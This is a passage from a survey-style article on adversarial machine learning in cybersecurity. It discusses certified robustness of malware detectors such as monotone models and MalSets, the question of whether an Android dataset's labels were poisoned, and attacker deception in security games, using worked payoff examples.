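The defence also depends on the attacker wanting to change the label in one direction, from malicious to harmless. It doesn't transfer easily to a problem like the 2019 challenge, where an attacker might want to pass off any of five types as any other. Fleshman and colleagues tried a multi-class version on images, and acknowledged that stronger attacks than those they tested defeat it.

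Kouzemtchenko (2018), working separately at Google, began with the same strict rule in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, then loosened it to regain accuracy. The simple proof above no longer works once some weights can be negative.

### Certificates since 2020

In 2020, Li and colleagues, who had won the AICS challenge the year before, still listed certified defence against malware as an open problem. Certificates for image classifiers usually guarantee that the label stays the same for every input within some distance of the original. Distance is a poor measure of changes to programs, so Li and colleagues noted that it was unclear which changes a malware certificate should cover.

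Some researchers adapted the distance-based methods anyway, including randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an input and chooses the most common label. A small change to the input can change only a limited number of these votes, so a large enough majority guarantees that the label stays the same. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), smoothing significantly reduced accuracy on Windows malware and, like other methods of this type, protects only against small changes. Such methods are therefore poorly suited to stopping attackers who can add megabytes of useless content.

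The same paper replaces distance with a list of permitted transformations. Its main result extends the non-negative rule to monotone detectors, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If no transformation on the list can lower any feature, then no sequence of those transformations can change a monotone detector's verdict from malicious to harmless. The paper also proves a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one acting on suitably processed features. So if making a detector monotone reduces its accuracy, the cause is, at least in principle, the choice of features.

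Many standard features fail the first condition. One is the share of a file's readable text that each character makes up, since adding more of one character lowers the share of the others. The researchers chose 40 features by hand that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in a file. They then ran eight black-box attacks on each of 200 malware samples. Monotone decision trees using these features withstood every attack but ranked malware above harmless files only 76.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary trees with the same features did so 92.3 percent of the time and resisted the attacks 99 percent of the time. On this evidence, requiring the trees to be monotone raises measured robustness by one percentage point and lowers ranking accuracy by 16.

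That trade-off is a bad one if the eight attacks represent what real attackers will do, but it may be a good one if they don't. The certificate is also limited because it assumes the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, which fits criminals who rent their malware but not the people who write it.

When the researchers used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the monotone trees resisted attacks only 73.5 percent of the time, slightly less than ordinary trees. A monotone detector offers no guarantee if the attacker can lower the values of its features. The paper's other system, ERDALT, tries to solve this problem by learning from examples of attacks how to combine fragile features into sturdier ones. For instance, if attackers can swap one system call for an equivalent, it can count the two together. ERDALT ranked files correctly 93.0 percent of the time and resisted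 attacks 96.0 percent of the time. However, its robustness depends on the examples it learns from, and the researchers don't claim a certificate for it.

The most promising result so far is MalSets, an Android detector that Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro presented in *More Is Never Less* (November 2026). MalSets is monotone without forcing every layer to be. It converts each feature of an app separately into a list of numbers, then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the features. Suppose the most suspicious feature gives 0.9 in some position, and fifty extra features give −0.05 each. Adding the values would produce −1.6, but the maximum stays at 0.9. Only the final step, which turns these maxima into a score, needs non-negative weights.

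MalSets also processes each feature as text, so it can use features that didn't exist when it was trained. Of the distinct features in the test period, 85 percent never appeared in the training year. Earlier monotone detectors did not use such features, and making one of them robust reduced its detection rate by about 13 percent.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on those from 2021 and testing on later ones. The simulated attackers could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each piece of malware, and the strongest had full knowledge of the model. None of the five attack methods got malware past MalSets, as the proof guarantees. More surprisingly, MalSets also had the highest F1 under attack of all the detectors compared, and matched the best of them when there was no attack.

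The MalSets detector still can't use evidence that a file is harmless, so it would flag the harmless file (1,1,1,1), as the simpler detector does. Its guarantee also excludes attackers who remove or disguise features, although Li and colleagues had already allowed some of their simulated Android attackers to hide features as well as add them.

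## Poisoning and security games: misleading a defender who learns

In poisoning, unlike evasion, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something that suits the attacker. David Martinez, one of the workshop's founders, defined poisoning slightly more broadly in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, as modifying training data so that training leaves the model "weakened or flawed".

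In symbols, training on data *D* produces parameters *θ(D)*. The attacker replaces *D* with some *D′* that they are able to bring about, and chooses it to maximise

*G(θ(D′))*,

where *G* is what the attacker gains from the resulting model. This is harder to plan than evasion, because for every *D′* the attacker has to work out what the defender would learn from it.

In the same volume, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech describes how his team fooled a model that detects worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). They sent a fake stream of network traffic alongside the real attack, which in effect manipulated the model's training data. Lee also describes an attacker who sends test packets to see which ones get through, then adds noise to the real attack until it looks normal. This second attack is black-box evasion rather than poisoning, because the model does not learn from it.

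Training data can also be wrong without an attack. Noise, such as packets that a sensor drops at random, usually favours nobody. Honest mislabelling is harder to tell apart from poisoning, because the mistakes can all favour one party. If every antivirus scanner misses one family of malware, a classifier trained on their verdicts will miss it too, just as it would if the malware's author had poisoned the labels.

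### Were the Android labels poisoned?

Li and colleagues, who won the 2019 challenge, ran into this problem with the Android apps on which they also tested their defence. The collection's creators had labelled the apps before 2015 using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners. They counted an app as malicious if at least two scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did.

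Li and colleagues obtained 54,829 of the apps listed as harmless and sent them to VirusTotal again. At least one scanner now flagged 12,496 of them, or 23 percent, mostly as adware or trojans. The collection had only 5,615 apps labelled malicious, so if the new flags were all correct, more than twice that many malicious apps had been listed as harmless.

They wrote that this suggested the training data had been "contaminated by the poisoning attack". But none of the causes they proposed involves an attacker: VirusTotal updates its scanners, it updates a file's report when a user asks for a new scan, and nobody can retrieve the old report afterwards. Some of the 12,496 apps may not be malware, since one scanner was enough to flag an app this time and the original rule required two.

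It seems better to reserve the word "poisoning" for tampering by an attacker, because out-of-date labels and tampering call for different responses. A defender can fix out-of-date labels by scanning the files again and dropping the doubtful ones, as Li and colleagues did. An attacker would react to that, perhaps by making sure the next batch also passed the second scan. There is a case for using the word more broadly, since a classifier trained on these labels learns the same errors whoever is to blame, and Martinez's phrase "weakened or flawed" would fit it. In the narrower sense, though, there is good evidence that the Android data were mislabelled but none that anyone poisoned them.

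An attacker could still have caused some of the errors. Suppose someone wrote a malicious app that no scanner recognised, and it entered the collection labelled as harmless. The app would then also have corrupted the training data of every classifier built on the collection. This would be an accident if whoever wrote it cared only about evading the scanners, but the dataset doesn't record intent. A group of mislabelled apps sharing an odd feature that later malware relies on would be a reason to suspect deliberate poisoning.

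The clean-up may also have made the defence look better than it is. Apps whose scanner verdicts change are probably harder than average to classify, and Li and colleagues removed them before setting aside their test data.

Few papers at the workshop seem to have been about poisoning, judging from their titles. Poisoning does not appear in the ten titles in AAAI's 2018 list or the seven in the first version of the 2022 index, even though Holt and colleagues named it in 2022 among the known weaknesses of AI systems. The organisers of the 2019 challenge excluded it by promising teams clean training data. The workshop did include work on a closely related problem from game theory, which Ross and colleagues listed among the relevant areas of AI in 2020.

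### Security games

A security game is a model in which a defender divides limited protection among targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. *Game Theory for Security* (2012) sets out the usual order of moves. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker watches until they have learned it, then makes the best attack they can. The policy is normally random, because an attacker who has learned a fixed schedule knows exactly when each target is unguarded. If the defender guards target *n* with probability *x*ₙ, an attacker who strikes there expects

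*x*ₙ*P*ₙ + (1 − *x*ₙ)*R*ₙ,

where *R*ₙ is the reward for hitting the target unguarded and *P*ₙ is the (lower) payoff for running into the guard.

Security systems have used these games to protect terminals at Los Angeles International Airport, ferries in US waters and wildlife in national parks, according to *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022).

Defenders rarely know how an attacker values the targets or how carefully the attacker chooses, so they estimate both from past attacks. Rangers, for example, record the snares they find and fit a model of where poachers set them. A common model is quantal response, in which the probability of an attack on target *n* is proportional to exp(*λU*ₙ), where *U*ₙ is the attacker's expected payoff there. An attacker with a large *λ* nearly always picks the best target, while one with *λ* = 0 picks at random.

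This can be exploited by the attacker, who produces the training data and can teach the defender a false model by deliberately striking the wrong targets. Nguyen and Sinha regard poisoning as the most similar attack in machine learning. Here, though, the attacker wants bad predictions only because they lead the defender to make bad decisions. The data are also all true. The attacks really happened where the rangers say they did, so checking the records, which exposed the bad Android labels, would find no errors. But to create each misleading entry, the attacker has to carry out a real attack on a worse target.

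Nguyen, Wellman and Sinha brought the subject to the workshop in *Deceitful Attacks in Security Games* (2018) and developed it over the next few years with several co-authors.

### When deceit pays

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. An attacker who runs into the guard gets nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender guards the first target with probability *p*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) from striking it and *p* from striking the second. The defender does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 3/4. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target.

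Now suppose the defender knows that one target is worth 3 and the other 1, but not which is which, and begins by guarding each with probability 1/2. An honest attacker strikes the target worth 3 and expects to gain 1.5, but reveals which target is worth more. A deceitful attacker first strikes the target worth 1 and expects to gain only 0.5. The defender concludes that this target is the more valuable one and guards the other with probability 1/4. The attacker then strikes the target worth 3 and expects to gain 3 × 3/4 = 2.25.

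Each round of deceit therefore costs 1.0, and each round of exploiting it gains 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. If the defender needs *k* rounds to draw a conclusion, whether true or false, and the attacker then gets *m* rounds before the defender notices the mistake, the net gain from deceit is

1.5*m* − *k*,

so deceit pays when *m* is more than two thirds of *k*. When one round of deceit is enough, a single round of exploitation leaves the attacker 0.5 ahead. When the defender needs two rounds of evidence but corrects the mistake after one, the attacker ends up 0.5 behind.

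A defender does worst if it learns once and never updates. Over 12 rounds, an attacker who deceives such a defender in two of them would collect 23.5, compared with 10.5 for an honest attacker. If the defender waits for more evidence, the attacker has to give up more to deceive it, but an honest attacker also collects 1.5 per round for longer.

Nguyen and Sinha studied larger games in which the defender fits a new model after every step. They wrote the attacker's problem as one optimisation with two others inside it, because the attack plan determines what the defender learns, and that determines where the guards go. They used gradient search to improve the plan, and tested the method on 60 randomly generated games with up to 50 attacks per step.

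With 12 targets and four steps, an attacker who knew that the defender used quantal response earned an average of 1.03 per step, compared with 0.03 without manipulation. An attacker who wrongly assumed quantal response earned 0.41 against one more complicated model and 0.20 against another. Planning for the most complicated model when the defender used the simplest left the attacker worse off than with no deceit. The average gain per step was also smaller over eight steps than over four. Nguyen and Sinha point out that the attacker gives up some immediate earnings to deceive at each step, and that late deceit has less influence on what the defender learns.

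The comparison probably exaggerates the value of deceit somewhat. The defender correctly assumed a fully rational attacker in the games without manipulation, but in the games with manipulation it used a model of attackers who make mistakes, which doesn't suit a rational attacker even if he is honest. A fairer baseline would be an honest attacker facing the same learning defender.

### A defender who expects deceit

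The defenders in those experiments took every attack at face value, and a sensible defender wouldn't. The two-target example, played for just two rounds, shows how much caution can achieve. The defender starts with an even split and then has three options: believe the first attack and guard that target with probability 3/4, hedge by guarding it with probability 2/3, or ignore the attack and keep the even split. The attacker's expected totals are:

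| Defender's response to the first attack | Honest attacker | Deceitful attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it (3/4) | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Hedge (2/3) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Ignore it (1/2) | 3.00 | 2.00 |

An attacker who knows the defender's rule will pick the larger number in each row, so hedging is the best of the three rules for the defender. A defender who refuses to learn gives the attacker no reason to deceive, but loses more than one who learns and is deceived.

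The defender also has to stick to the hedge. After an honest attack on the first target, the defender would do better to guard it with probability 3/4 than 2/3, and an attacker who expects that switch will go back to lying. Adversarial training is also a two-player game, but there the defender plays both sides, so it doesn't have to convince an attacker that it will keep to its strategy.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, worked this out for a defender who faces several possible types of attacker. The defender starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

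probability of a type, given the attacks ∝ prior probability × probability that this type would make those attacks.

The last factor takes deceit into account. In the two-target example, suppose both types are equally likely and each lies 30 percent of the time. If the second target is attacked, there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker prefers the first. A defender who assumed attackers never lie would put that chance at zero.

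Nguyen and colleagues computed equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In their main model, the two sides move at the same time, so the attacker doesn't see the defender's probabilities before striking. They found that attackers lied most when the defender was unsure of their type, since a nearly certain defender's beliefs are hard to change. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards to cover them all.

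They then compared defenders in three-round games with five targets and two types of attacker. A deceitful attacker gained a lot against a defender who assumed honesty, but much less against one who anticipated deceit. This strongly counters the more pessimistic results, but finding an equilibrium for games of this size took more than 24 minutes, and the time grew quickly with the number of targets.

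For the usual order of moves, in which the defender commits first, they also proved that a game with two targets, two types and one guard has an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. The theorem assumes that an attacker who runs into the guard suffers a loss, whereas in the example above the attacker merely gets nothing. It also does not rule out other equilibria in which the attacker lies. Nguyen and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it does not cover games with more than two targets.

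In other follow-ups, Nguyen and Xu (2019) asked how this kind of deceit changes the equilibrium (*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*), and Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) developed a way for a wary defender to estimate the attacker's true behaviour from data the attacker has manipulated (*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*).

### Would real attackers do this?

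All of this work assumes that the defender knows things a real ranger or network administrator does not. The defender in the example knew that the targets were worth 3 and 1 in some order, and the defender in the 2019 paper knew every possible type of attacker and how likely each one was. If the list of types is wrong, the best response to it may be wrong as well.

It's also unclear how many attackers are patient enough. Defenders adopted models like quantal response because people often fail to choose the best target, but the deceitful attacker plans perfectly rationally and only pretends to make mistakes. Poachers seem especially unlikely to do this. If many of them work separately, the one who misleads the rangers by setting snares in a bad spot makes the whole sacrifice, while the others share the benefit. A single organised group that attacks the same company for months is a better fit,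 because it would benefit from its own sacrifice. But it would still have to guess how the company learns, and Nguyen and Sinha's results show that a wrong guess can lose most of the gain.

The objection is weaker when the deception happens within a single attack. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), an attacker moves across a network of points towards one of two goals while the defender adds protection to one goal at a time. The attacker may first head for the wrong goal to draw the defences there, and the defender plans for this. The feint requires only a detour, and the attacker benefits from it in the same attack.
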